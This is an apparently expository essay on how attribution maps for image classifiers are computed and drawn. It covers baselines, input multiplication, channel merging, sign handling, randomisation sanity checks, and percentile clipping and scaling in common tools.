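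Their further claim that multiplying by the input brings benefits only for images, which would suggest that its appeal is visual, seems too strong. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, compared methods on synthetic non-image data. In a test that kept the features with the most positive attributions, integrated gradients scored 3.67 and the plain gradient 0.10, little better than random. When features were ranked by magnitude instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.91 and 0.84. Integrated gradients averages gradients as well as multiplying, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication, but it doesn't support the idea that contribution methods are useful only for images.

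A more damaging objection is that the factor (x − x′) brings the photograph into the attribution. With a black baseline, this factor is the photograph. Even if the average gradients were pure noise of uniform strength, multiplying them by x would still produce a speckled copy of the photograph.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect by replacing an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. From the third layer on, the maps from integrated gradients looked random unless they were multiplied by the pixel values. Leaving out the multiplication also roughly halved a standard measure of structural similarity between the maps. In both versions, the ranking of pixels by attribution had almost no correlation with the original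 ranking, so the multiplied maps kept the photograph's visible structure but not the ranking. A text classifier showed no comparable effect, where word representations have no such visible structure and each word's score was the sum of many signed values.

These results come from small samples, with ten random trials per layer and an average over ten images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend making the map both with and without the factor, to see how much of the structure comes from the input, but they don't conclude that the factor is always wrong. Their numerical scores can't be used to tell which version is more accurate, because they tested the version with the factor using the full change from the baseline and the version without it using small random noise.

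### Dropping the factor

The simplest remedy is to leave out the multiplication. This reduces gradient times input to the plain gradient, and integrated gradients to the average derivative along the path, which still works better than the plain gradient when the function flattens out.

In the two-pixel detector with a black baseline, the ball's value becomes −0.5 and the background's becomes 1. The ball is visible, but the values now add up to 0.5 rather than the score of 1. They measure sensitivity, and a caption that calls them contributions would be wrong. The baseline still has an effect because it determines which images the path passes through.

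Maps made without multiplying by pixel values tend to look noisier. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the multiplication makes maps simpler and sharper, though it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. Brocki and Chung reply that the noise may accurately reflect how the model behaves. They argue that a researcher who wants a smoother map should smooth it openly afterwards.

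### Choosing another baseline

Keeping the factor and changing the baseline preserves completeness. A white baseline brings back the black ball and hides white objects, and any other single colour hides objects of that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* works through several alternatives:

- The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its own, so no difference is ever zero. It amounts to a kind of negative of the photograph and contains a lot of information about it, so it is hard to regard as an absence of input.
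- A blurred copy of the photograph is a more natural picture of missing detail. It favours fine texture and edges, however, and deep inside a uniformly black object the blurred copy is black as well, so the attribution there is zero.
- Random noise has no single colour to hide, but some of its pixels will happen to be close to the photograph's, which leaves specks of low attribution. Adding the noise to the photograph itself gives a baseline that is closer to the original, with the same weakness.

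The choice of baseline has a large effect on measured quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a measure on which higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. But the paper's new method, which takes a different path from baseline to photograph, got its highest score, 0.345, with the zero baseline.

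Morasso and colleagues suggest looking for a baseline on the network's decision boundary, where it favours no class over another. Neutrality in this sense differs from a uniformly low score, and it depends on the network rather than on what looks empty to a person. They have tested the idea only on synthetic examples. In medicine, a low score is not enough to make an image a good baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that a black, blurred or noisy image is nothing like a plausible scan, so the path from it runs through images unlike any the model has seen.

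### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced, averages over a whole collection of baselines, usually the training images:

aᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average runs over randomly drawn baselines x′ and positions α between 0 and 1. A black pixel now gets an attribution of zero only if every baseline is black at that pixel or the terms cancel. The attributions still satisfy a form of completeness, since they add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the average score over the baselines. In the two-pixel detector, averaging equally over the black and white baselines gives the ball and the background 0.5 each.

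Cancellation is a real limitation. In a linear model the formula reduces to

aᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of x′ᵢ)

so a pixel of exactly average brightness gets zero, whatever its weight. With a weight of 3 and baselines of 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.5 gets 1.5 from one and −1.5 from the other. Deep networks are not linear, and their gradients vary from one baseline to the next, so the cancellation will rarely be exact. Even so, averaging may weaken the attributions of grey objects in much the same way as a grey baseline does. A defender of contributions would see nothing wrong with this, since a pixel of average brightness does nothing to set the image apart from the average.

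In Erion and colleagues' tests on synthetic data, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) explains that averaging over baselines makes any single one less likely to dominate the result. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects that expected gradients treats good and bad baselines alike, and proposes scoring them first. Training images are realistic baselines for medical scans, but they show other people's anatomy, so the images halfway along the path are implausible blends of two patients.

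The method also needs more computation for the same precision. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples per map and found that the sum approached its target more slowly than with integrated gradients. The method takes the most computation when researchers calculate attributions at every training step. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per step with 32 baselines per image, about 130 times the 0.0086 seconds that a faster method took. Erion and colleagues found that one sample per image is enough in training, because the errors average out over many steps. For a single picture, a few hundred samples are usually practical.

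### When the picture multiplies again

Displaying a black-baseline attribution as a masked image, as the 2017 blog post did, multiplies by the photograph a second time. Write ḡ for the average gradient at a grey pixel of brightness x. The attribution is x · ḡ, and the mask is proportional to it. Multiplying the mask by the photograph gives a displayed brightness proportional to

x · (x · ḡ) = x² · ḡ

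For pixels with equal average gradients, and with the mask scaled so that a white pixel gets 1, the results are:

| Brightness in the photograph | Mask value | Brightness in the masked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pixel at 0.2 therefore appears at 0.04, or about 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, which most viewers would take for black. To look as bright as the white pixel, it would need an average gradient 25 times as large as the white pixel's.

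Changing the backdrop does not solve the problem. On a white backdrop, a pixel's difference from the backdrop is its mask value times its distance from white, which is x · (1 − x) when the average gradients are equal. This is zero for black pixels because their attribution is zero, and for white pixels because they match the backdrop. The difference is greatest at mid-grey, where it is 0.25. A white backdrop hides white objects and still does not reveal the black ball, which becomes a white patch.

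### Finding out which multiplication hid an object

One can find the cause by examining the attributions for the object's pixels before they are drawn, along with the two factors that produced them, the average gradient and (x − x′). The software has to save the average gradient separately, because dividing the attribution by (x − x′) fails where both are zero.

| Attribution | Difference from baseline | Average gradient | Why the object is missing |
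|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Not zero | Large | The display multiplied it by dark pixels |
| Zero | Zero | Large | The attribution method multiplied it by zero |
| Near zero | Not zero | Near zero | The score barely responds to these pixels along the path |

Someone who can run the software but can't access the separate factors can draw the attributions as a heatmap. If the object appears there, the masked image was hiding it. If it doesn't, the next step is to recompute the attributions with a baseline of a very different colour. If the object then appears, it was probably missing because it matched the old baseline, though changing the baseline also changes the path and therefore the gradients. Recolouring the object in the photograph and seeing whether the score changes gives a rough independent check.

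Both multiplications can hide a black ball at once, and then fixing only one doesn't reveal it. In the two-pixel detector, a white baseline raises the ball's mask value from 0 to 1, but the masked image still shows a black ball on a black background.

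## Combining colour channels and handling negative values

A pixel's three channel attributions can differ in sign, but a heatmap that runs from dark to bright can show only one non-negative value per pixel. Software therefore has to merge the channels and remove the signs, and the order of these two steps can change which of two pixels ranks higher.

Compare a pixel whose channels have attributions of +3, −2 and −1 with one that has +1 in every channel:

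| Rule | (+3, −2, −1) | (+1, +1, +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then take the absolute value | 0 | 3 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 6 | 3 |
| Keep the largest absolute value | 3 | 1 |

The first rule makes the first pixel invisible, while the second rule makes it twice as bright as the second pixel. The two rules give the same result only when no two channels have opposite signs.

The ranking matters because later steps select pixels by percentile. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which ten are like the first, ten are like the second, and 980 have attributions of zero. Adding the channels first puts the ten pixels with +1 in every channel in the top 1 per cent, while taking absolute values first puts the ten like the second there. A picture showing only the top 1 per cent would therefore highlight entirely different pixels depending on the order, although the attributions are the same.

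Colour channels can be added before or after taking absolute values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the channels and then takes the absolute value. Captum also adds first, then applies the user's sign setting, which is the absolute value by default. The 2017 post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog takes absolute values first. Captum users can do the same by taking absolute values before passing the attributions to the drawing function. In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) concede that keeping the largest absolute value across channels may seem arbitrary, but say that almost every later paper on saliency maps does so.

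### What each rule measures

For the plain gradient, each rule gives the effect of a different small change to the pixel. For the pixel with derivatives of +3, −2 and −1, raising all three channels by 0.1 changes the score by 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0. Raising red by 0.1 and lowering green and blue by 0.1 changes it by 0.6. Changing only one channel by 0.1 changes it by at most 0.3. These are the three values in the table, multiplied by 0.1.

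The network in this example responds to the pixel's redness but not to its overall brightness. Adding the channels first hides that response, which would be a serious loss in a picture of how a network tells ripe tomatoes from green ones. For X-rays, software often copies one grey value into all three channels. The channels then can't vary separately, so adding them first is the right choice.

Adding the channels first also makes sense for integrated gradients, whose attributions are contributions to the score. If red contributed 3 and the other channels took away 3, the pixel's net contribution was zero. Signed totals preserve completeness, which absolute values break. The two pixels in the table contributed 3 between them, but taking absolute values first gives a total of 9.

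### What a negative value means

A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the score, not that the pixel is evidence against the class. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball".

For this reason they suggest treating photographs and handwritten digits differently. In MNIST, a standard collection of digit images, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient is consistently evidence for the class. In ImageNet photographs the sign depends on the context, and they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures, as judged by eye. They offer the ball only as a possible explanation.

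Integrated gradients only partly avoids this problem. With a black baseline, the difference between the pixel and the baseline is never negative, so the attribution takes the sign of the average gradient. In the two-pixel detector from the previous section, a nearly black ball of brightness 0.1 gets −0.05 from a black baseline and +0.9 from a white one. A red-and-green picture made with the black baseline would mark the ball as evidence against the class, when the attribution means that a slightly blacker ball would have scored higher. The caption should therefore state the baseline as well as the meaning of the colours.

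### Separate maps for positive and negative values

Llorente and colleagues think that discarding the sign of the gradients loses useful information, even for photographs. They also object to drawing signed gradients on a single scale from black to white, because a gradient of zero then appears mid-grey and looks moderately important. Instead, they draw one map of the positive gradients and another of the negative, each with zero as black.

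They tested these maps on two sets of photographs by blackening pixels in order of importance and recording how often the network kept its original answer. A lower score means blackening the pixels the map ranked highest changed the answer sooner. For a pre-trained ResNet-18, the usual unsigned map scored 0.28 and the positive map 0.21. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, the scores were 0.49 and 0.37. Whitening pixels in the order given by the negative map brought similar improvements over the unsigned map.

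However, the test favours the signed maps. Darkening a pixel with a positive gradient should lower the score, while an unsigned map also includes pixels whose darkening should raise it. The results are good evidence that the sign helps predict the effect of a particular change, but they don't show that people understand two maps better than one.

The order of the steps matters here too. Llorente and colleagues separate the signs within each channel and then keep the largest value, so the pixel with +3, −2 and −1 appears in the positive map at 3 and in the negative map at 2. If the software added the channels first, as Captum does, the values would sum to zero and the pixel would appear in neither map.

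Separate maps can also hide the relative size of positive and negative values. Suppose the largest positive attribution is 10 and the largest negative one is −40. If each map has its own scale, both pixels appear at full strength. On a shared scale, the positive pixel would appear at a quarter of the negative pixel's strength. Captum uses separate scales when the user requests a positive and a negative map, and a shared scale for a single heatmap with both signs.

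Sundararajan and colleagues consider it part of graphical integrity to show positive and negative values in different colours, and call ignoring the sign potentially dangerous. But they found that many negative values add little information. These often lie beside positive values along the same edge, as all of them did in the fireboat picture, probably because the network detects edges. In other pictures, an entire feature can count against the prediction, as the interior of the retinal lesion did. They recommend showing experts both signs at first, then suppressing the negative values if they are mostly redundant.

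Shrinking or blurring a signed map can also accidentally cancel paired positive and negative values along an edge, since neighbouring values of +4 and −4 average to 0. Taking absolute values first gives an average of 4.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

A saliency picture that drops the signs of its values can look much the same for two very different networks. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They randomised the weights from the output layer down and compared the resulting maps with the trained network's by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They averaged over 200 images each from ImageNet and MNIST, and concluded that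 random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by this measure and to the eye.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied that two choices in the analysis had produced this result. The first was to compare absolute values. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 in the trained network and −4, −3, 2 and 1 in the randomised one. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but −0.2 with the signs kept. Sundararajan and Taly tested only integrated gradients, and only on digits. On 50 digit images, the correlation fell to 0.0 when they kept the signs.

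The second choice was to include black pixels. Nearly 80 per cent of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels get zero from any network. If two unrelated lists of positive numbers share a fraction p of zeros in the same places, their rank correlation is about

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the entries are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. A correlation near 1 was therefore almost no evidence about the networks. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by pixel values, since multiplying the same digit by two unrelated random lists gave 0.42.

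Sundararajan and Taly drew positive and negative values in separate colour channels, and parts of an image of the digit 8 switched sign as they randomised the network. The sum of the attributions also shrank towards zero, but the pictures didn't show this because each had its own scale. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and did not claim that the method is trustworthy.

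Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) then expanded the workshop paper into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to address these concerns, and measured the correlation both with and without signs. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, as we would expect if the reply were right. But the shape of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the maps were still similar on two measures of visual structure, even though these used signed values. Dropping the signs therefore explains the high rank correlation better than it explains the visible bird, much of which came from multiplying by the photograph.

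In a second test, networks were trained on randomly shuffled labels, so they could only memorise the answers. For the same two methods, the attributions changed, particularly in sign, but the shape of the digit remained. An analyst could have mistaken the pictures for genuine explanations.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative gradients during the backward pass, so no choice of display can restore them.

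The two sides still disagreed about scale. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged that rescaling each map hides the total attribution, but maintained that this would not affect how people perceive the pictures. Neither side tested this on viewers, and Sundararajan and Taly said more work was needed on how viewers interpret the differences.

### What later work settled

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) later agreed, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the randomisation test needs signed values where the sign carries meaning. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed their rank correlations on signed values, and found them near zero as soon as they had randomised the last layer. They attribute the greater sensitivity of their text classifier's scores partly to signed values cancelling in the sum. Adding the colour channels before taking absolute values allows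 the same kind of cancellation, though with only three values.

Binder and colleagues raise a different objection, that the test favours noise. A map of random numbers is unrelated to any other map, so it gets an excellent score while explaining nothing. Some similarity after randomisation is also legitimate. If the intact lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake matter. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps, but can't rank the methods that pass.

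They support this with a second test, in which they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, also did better than those two. Their mathematical argument about noise doesn't depend on which method one prefers.

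The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed the sanity check.

Reports of the test still don't always make clear how signs were handled. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean that the researchers dropped the signs of the attributions or only the sign of the correlation. Only the first would repeat the original problem.

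### Keeping the colour channels

Payne and colleagues keep the channels separate by showing the red, green and blue attributions in their own colours. They propose two displays, neither of which includes the photograph. The unsigned display takes the absolute value in each channel, clips extreme values and scales the result from black to full brightness. The signed display starts from mid-grey and brightens a channel for a positive value or darkens it for a negative one.

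If the largest magnitude is 3 and nothing needs clipping, some example pixels have these red, green and blue values, rounded to whole numbers:

| Attributions | Unsigned display | Signed display |
|---|---|---|
| (+3, −2, −1) | 255, 170, 85 (orange) | 255, 43, 85 (pinkish red) |
| (+1, +1, +1) | 85, 85, 85 (dark grey) | 170, 170, 170 (light grey) |
| (−3, 0, 0) | 255, 0, 0 (red) | 0, 128, 128 (dark teal) |
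| (0, +3, +3) | 0, 255, 255 (cyan) | 128, 255, 255 (pale cyan) |

The first pixel disappears when software adds the channels, but both displays show it and show that its red channel has the largest attribution. The signed display loses only what clipping and rounding remove, so software could calculate the unsigned picture from it. Payne and colleagues still recommend using the two together because large magnitudes are easier to spot against black.

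But viewers have to learn what the colours mean. Red in the unsigned display means that the red channel had a large attribution, whatever the pixel's colour in the photograph. In the signed display, dark teal means that red counted against the score, while pale cyan means that green and blue counted in its favour. These meanings are quite different, but the two colours have the same hue and differ only in lightness. Equal attributions can also look unequal, because pure green appears much brighter than pure blue on a screen. Llorente and colleagues warn against showing zero as mid-grey, as the signed display does.

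Payne and colleagues tested their attribution measures with numerical scores and illustrated the displays with examples, but they did not test whether viewers could read the displays. The displays seem best suited to researchers studying how a network uses colour. Greyscale scans have no separate channels to preserve, so the only choice is between a signed and an unsigned map.

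## Clipping at a percentile and setting the brightness scale

Once the software has merged the colour channels and dealt with the signs, it converts each pixel's single number to a brightness. The most direct rule divides every attribution by the largest in the image and multiplies by 255. This satisfies graphical integrity but tends to produce a nearly black picture with a few bright dots.

### Why an unclipped map looks almost black

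A single extreme pixel sets the top of the brightness scale and pushes almost all the other pixels towards the bottom. Smilkov and colleagues note that researchers had already used such pixels to make adversarial examples, which are photographs with alterations too small for people to notice but enough to change a network's output.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that the 500 pixels with the largest attributions in the fireboat image held only 7.7 per cent of the total attribution. A picture of those pixels alone looked much like the unclipped map, so most of the other 92.3 per cent was too dark to see.

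They also used 63 images to count the pixels needed to account for most of the attribution. To see 80 per cent of it, a viewer would need about 150,000 of the million pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image to be visible, but the unclipped pictures showed only about 500. The figures were similar for integrated gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation, so the long tail is not specific to one method. They leave open whether training networks or computing attributions differently would shorten the tail.

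These pictures lack coverage, the share of the total attribution that is bright enough to see. Sundararajan and colleagues would have preferred to measure it in recognisable features, such as water jets, but used pixels because they are easier to count. A person can often recognise a jet from some of its pixels, so the pixel count may understate what viewers make out. But viewers could not recognise the jets on the right of the fireboat picture, which were missing altogether.

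### What clipping gains and costs

Clipping lowers the top of the scale. With a cap c, a pixel with a positive attribution a gets the mask value

m = min(a/c, 1)

Every pixel below the cap becomes brighter by the same factor, which is the old maximum divided by c.

For the fireboat image, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the positive attributions from largest to smallest and found the pixel at which the running total reached 75 per cent. The largest attribution was about 25 times as large as this pixel's. If the brightest pixel is shown at brightness 255, this one is shown at about 10, which they consider indistinguishable from black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to about 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50. The viewer can now see this pixel and all those ranked above it, which together account for 75 per cent of the positive attribution.

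Clipping sacrifices graphical integrity at the top of the range. Pixels above the cap all look equally bright, while those below it keep their true ratios to one another. If one pixel is above the cap and another is below, the picture understates their ratio by a factor of a/c, where a is the larger attribution and c is the cap. For the brightest fireboat pixel, that factor was about 5.

Sundararajan and colleagues accept this because it affects only 1 per cent of the pixels. That seems reasonable for a picture meant to show which parts of the scene mattered, but the top 1 per cent of pixels can hold much more than 1 per cent of the attribution. In the hundred-pixel example, the top pixel holds 22 per cent. The top 1 per cent also includes the pixels a viewer may most want to compare.

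In the same example, coverage depends on how bright a pixel must be to count as visible. Without clipping, the three groups of pixels have brightnesses of 255, 51 and 5. With a cap of 20.8, they have brightnesses of 255, 245 and 25. Clipping therefore raises coverage from 61 to 100 per cent if a viewer can see anything brighter than 20, but leaves it at 61 per cent if the viewer needs a brightness of 30. Sundararajan and colleagues treat 10 as invisible and 50 as visible, which doesn't settle whether 25 is visible.

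Clipping is only one way to compress the range, and it was chosen for its simplicity. Taking the square root of every attribution would also turn a ratio of 25 into 5, and it would preserve the order of all the pixels, including the brightest, which makes it better for finding the strongest few. But the square root distorts ratios everywhere, since a pixel with four times the attribution would look only twice as bright, so clipping is better for comparing the bulk of the pixels.

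Sundararajan and colleagues drew attributions for a photograph of a retina with a severe form of diabetic retinopathy. The unclipped picture left out many of the bleeds and small bulges in blood vessels that doctors look for, particularly at the lower right, and clipping brought them out. The clipped picture also highlighted the notch at the edge of the photograph, which the network may have learned as a shortcut. But highlighting more of the image also adds clutter, and ophthalmologists who compared such pairs preferred the unclipped pictures about two to one.

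### Two rules that sound alike

Clipping the top few per cent can refer to pixels or to total attribution. The percentile rule sorts the pixels and finds the value that 99 per cent of them do not exceed. Captum's cumulative-sum rule sorts the values from smallest to largest, adds them up until the running total reaches 98 per cent of the whole, and takes the last value added as the limit. The remaining 2 per cent of summed attribution corresponds to Captum's "outlier_perc" setting, which is 2 by default.

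The hundred-pixel example has one attribution of 100, nine of 20 and ninety of 2. If we number the sorted pixels from 0 to 99, the 99th percentile lies at position 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, just past the last pixel with a value of 20. Linear interpolation goes a hundredth of the way from 20 to 100:

20 + 0.01 × 80 = 20.8

Under Captum's rule, the target is 98 per cent of 460, or 450.8. The ninety faint pixels add up to 180, and the nine middle ones bring the total to 360. The last pixel, with a value of 100, takes the total past 450.8, so the limit is 100 and nothing is clipped.

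| Rule | Limit | One pixel at 100 | Nine pixels at 20 | Ninety pixels at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 99.9th percentile of pixels | 92.1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 99th percentile of pixels | 20.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Top 2% of summed attribution | 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top 22% of summed attribution | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The nine middle pixels are nearly as bright as the top one under the percentile rule, and a fifth as bright under Captum's default. A Captum user would have to raise the setting from 2 to 22 to get a picture similar to the one produced by clipping at the 99th percentile.

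Interpolation hardly matters in an image much larger than a hundred pixels, but the two rules can still differ greatly. In the fireboat image, 500 pixels held 7.7 per cent of the attribution, so the strongest 2 per cent of the attribution can occupy at most about 130 pixels. Clipping a million-pixel image at the 99th percentile affects about 10,000 pixels.

The percentile rule also depends on how much empty space surrounds the object. Suppose we surround the hundred-pixel image with 900 black pixels, to which integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution. The 99th percentile falls from 20.8 to 2.18, and the mask value of the ninety faint pixels rises from 0.10 to 0.92, although their attributions have not changed. Captum's limit stays at 100, because zeros add nothing to the sum. The percentile rule's sensitivity to borders is a concern for medical scans, which often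 have wide black margins.

If fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels have any attribution, the 99th percentile can be zero, and the software can't divide by it. signxai, a library that also uses the 99th percentile by default, checks for this case and leaves the map unscaled. Captum's rule gives a positive limit whenever some attribution is not zero, but its default of 2 per cent may clip too little to make a long-tailed map readable.

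You can't always tell from a setting's name whether a percentage is of pixels or of attribution. For example, *visualization.py*, a file of integrated gradients code on GitHub, passes a setting called "clip_above_percentile" to a function whose name refers to a threshold "by top percentage", and neither name makes this clear. A caption should give the number and the quantity it refers to.

### Clipping the faint pixels

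A lower limit removes faint pixels that clutter the picture. Software can apply one in several ways, which treat the surviving pixels differently. With a lower limit L and an upper limit U, it can:

- subtract L from everything, so that m = (a − L)/(U − L), with negative results set to 0;
- set values below L to 0 and leave the rest at a/U;
- raise values below L to L, and then divide by U.

The table shows the results for L = 10 and U = 50.

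| Attribution | Subtract the limit | Set low values to 0 | Raise low values to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pixel at 24 has twice the attribution of one at 12, but subtracting a lower limit of 10 makes it look seven times as bright. Setting values below the limit to 0 instead preserves this ratio, but creates a jump at the limit, where a pixel at 9.9 is black and one at 10 has a mask value of 0.20. Raising values below the limit to the limit itself hides nothing and turns the background grey, unless a later step subtracts the limit.

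Sundararajan and colleagues used a lower limit at the 30th percentile for their retinal pictures. They write in the caption of their example that values below the limit are clipped to it, but in their account of the experiment they write that these values are set to zero. The difference probably had little visible effect, because the 30th percentile of a long-tailed distribution is usually close to zero.

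A higher limit removes more of the attribution, though often a smaller share than the share of pixels it hides. If 15 per cent of the pixels hold 80 per cent of the attribution, the other 85 per cent share the remaining 20. Hiding the faintest 70 per cent of pixels then removes at most about a sixth of the total. But a viewer may need to see a large region of faint pixels, for instance if a network relies on the texture of the whole sky.

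### How rescaling can move zero

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range:

m = (a − smallest)/(largest − smallest)

Mapping the smallest value to black in effect sets a lower limit that nobody chose. In the hundred-pixel example the smallest value is 2, so the ninety faint pixels become completely black, although they hold 39 per cent of the attribution. Black marks the lowest attribution in the image, which may not be zero.

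The problem is worse for signed maps, because the colour for "no influence" changes. If the attributions run from −10 to 30 and the colours run from blue through white to red, zero falls a quarter of the way along the scale, in pale blue, and white marks 10. A pixel at 5 is also pale blue, so it looks as if it counted against the prediction even though it counted in favour.

DIANNA, another explanation library, uses a blue-white-red scale with no fixed limits by default, so the plotting software takes the smallest and largest values in the map as the limits, and white may not mark zero. Users can prevent this by setting limits equally far from zero, such as −30 and 30. signxai does this automatically, and Captum keeps zero in place by only dividing the values, without subtracting anything.

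### Defaults in three common tools

The saliency library from PAIR, a research group at Google, adds up the absolute values of the channels and clips the result at a given percentile, according to a 2020 copy of its documentation. Singla and colleagues, who link to this code for their own maps, describe capping values at the 99th percentile and then scaling them to between 0 and 1.

SHAP, a widely used library for explaining models, clips values in its image plot but offers no setting to control this. A 2024 copy of the code on Snyk, a software security site, sets the limits at plus and minus the 99.9th percentile of the absolute values. In the hundred-pixel example the limit is 92.1, so the nine middle pixels come out at 0.22, close to Captum's 0.20 and far from the 0.96 that the 99th percentile gives.

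Google's Vertex AI lets users set both an upper and a lower clipping percentile. For integrated gradients, Google Cloud suggests starting with 99.9 and 70, which are also the defaults in *visualization.py*. For XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, it recommends no clipping, because the colour scale already distinguishes high from low attributions.

Google Cloud's guide describes the upper setting as excluding attributions above the percentile from the highlighted areas. Taken literally, this would hide the most important pixels, but the setting presumably caps their values instead. The guide also shows the same kind of map at three levels of clipping, labelled "Highly predictive only", "Moderately predictive" and "Almost all". These labels describe the effect well enough, but a user who sees only one of the three maps could mistake the size of the highlighted area for a fact about the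 model.

### When every image has its own scale

Most of these rules calculate the limit from each image's own attributions. Multiplying all of those attributions by the same positive number then leaves the picture unchanged, because the limit changes by the same factor.

Suppose a network gives "fireboat" a probability of 0.9 for one photograph, 0.009 for another and almost 0 for the baseline. The integrated gradients attributions then add up to about 0.9 for the first photograph and 0.009 for the second. If the two maps have the same pattern, each value in the second is a hundredth of the matching value in the first. Scaling each map by its own percentile makes the two pictures identical, so a viewer would see equally strong evidence for a fireboat in both.

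Scaling each map separately makes sense when comparing attribution methods. The plain gradient and integrated gradients measure different quantities, so a shared scale would make one look stronger for no useful reason. Singla and colleagues rely on separate scaling when they compare two versions of their own method. They prove that the two results are nearly proportional under certain conditions, and conclude that the pictures will be similar. Separate scaling is a defect when comparing one method's maps across images or stages of training, because it hides differences in overall magnitude.

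*introduce max_val parameter in image plot*, a proposed change to SHAP, describes such a case. Its author was building an app to show how a network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones, by explaining the same image at different points in training. The colour scale changed with every plot, so the sequence no longer made visual sense. The proposal would let users set the scale's limit, but SHAP's current documentation lists no such setting. In the 2024 code, passing all the maps to the function in one call would have a similar effect, because SHAP calculates a single limit for all the maps in a call.

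Captum warns users that a picture may be misleading if its limit is below 0.00001. The warning catches some maps that are little more than rounding errors, but a low limit doesn't reliably indicate a weak response. Each attribution also gets smaller when the same total is spread over more pixels, and attributions of a probability are often much smaller than those of a raw score.

The easiest precaution is to print the missing numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling each picture with the class and the network's score for it. A numbered colour bar would also help, although the pictures would still look equally strong.

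### Sharing limits across a set of images

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a way to show what a network responds to in a photograph by exaggerating those features. It uses attributions as a mask that controls where the changes are visible. Scaling each mask separately was a problem because it could tone down the banana features in a photograph full of bananas and amplify trivial traces in one with no bananas, until the two masks looked alike.

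The remedy is to pool the attributions from a large set of natural images and take both limits from the pool. If P₁ and P₂ are the values at two chosen percentiles of all the pooled attributions, then

m = 0 if a ≤ P₁

m = (a − P₁)/(P₂ − P₁) if a lies between P₁ and P₂

m = 1 if a ≥ P₂

A mask can now be entirely black if the network doesn't respond to the feature anywhere in the image, or entirely white if it responds everywhere. The formula works with any attribution method.

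The table compares the hundred-pixel image with a weaker copy whose attributions (10, 2 and 0.2) are a tenth as large. P₁ is the smallest value and P₂ is the 99th percentile, calculated first for each image separately and then for all 200 pixels together.

| Pixels | Strong image, own limits | Weak image, own limits | Strong image, shared limits | Weak image, shared limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
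| Top one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Nine middle | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Ninety faint | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The two images look the same when each has its own limits, but the weak image looks visibly weaker when they share limits of 0.2 and 20. Its nine middle pixels are then almost black, so a viewer can no longer see how its attributions are arranged. The strong image also loses detail, because ten of its pixels now have full brightness instead of one.

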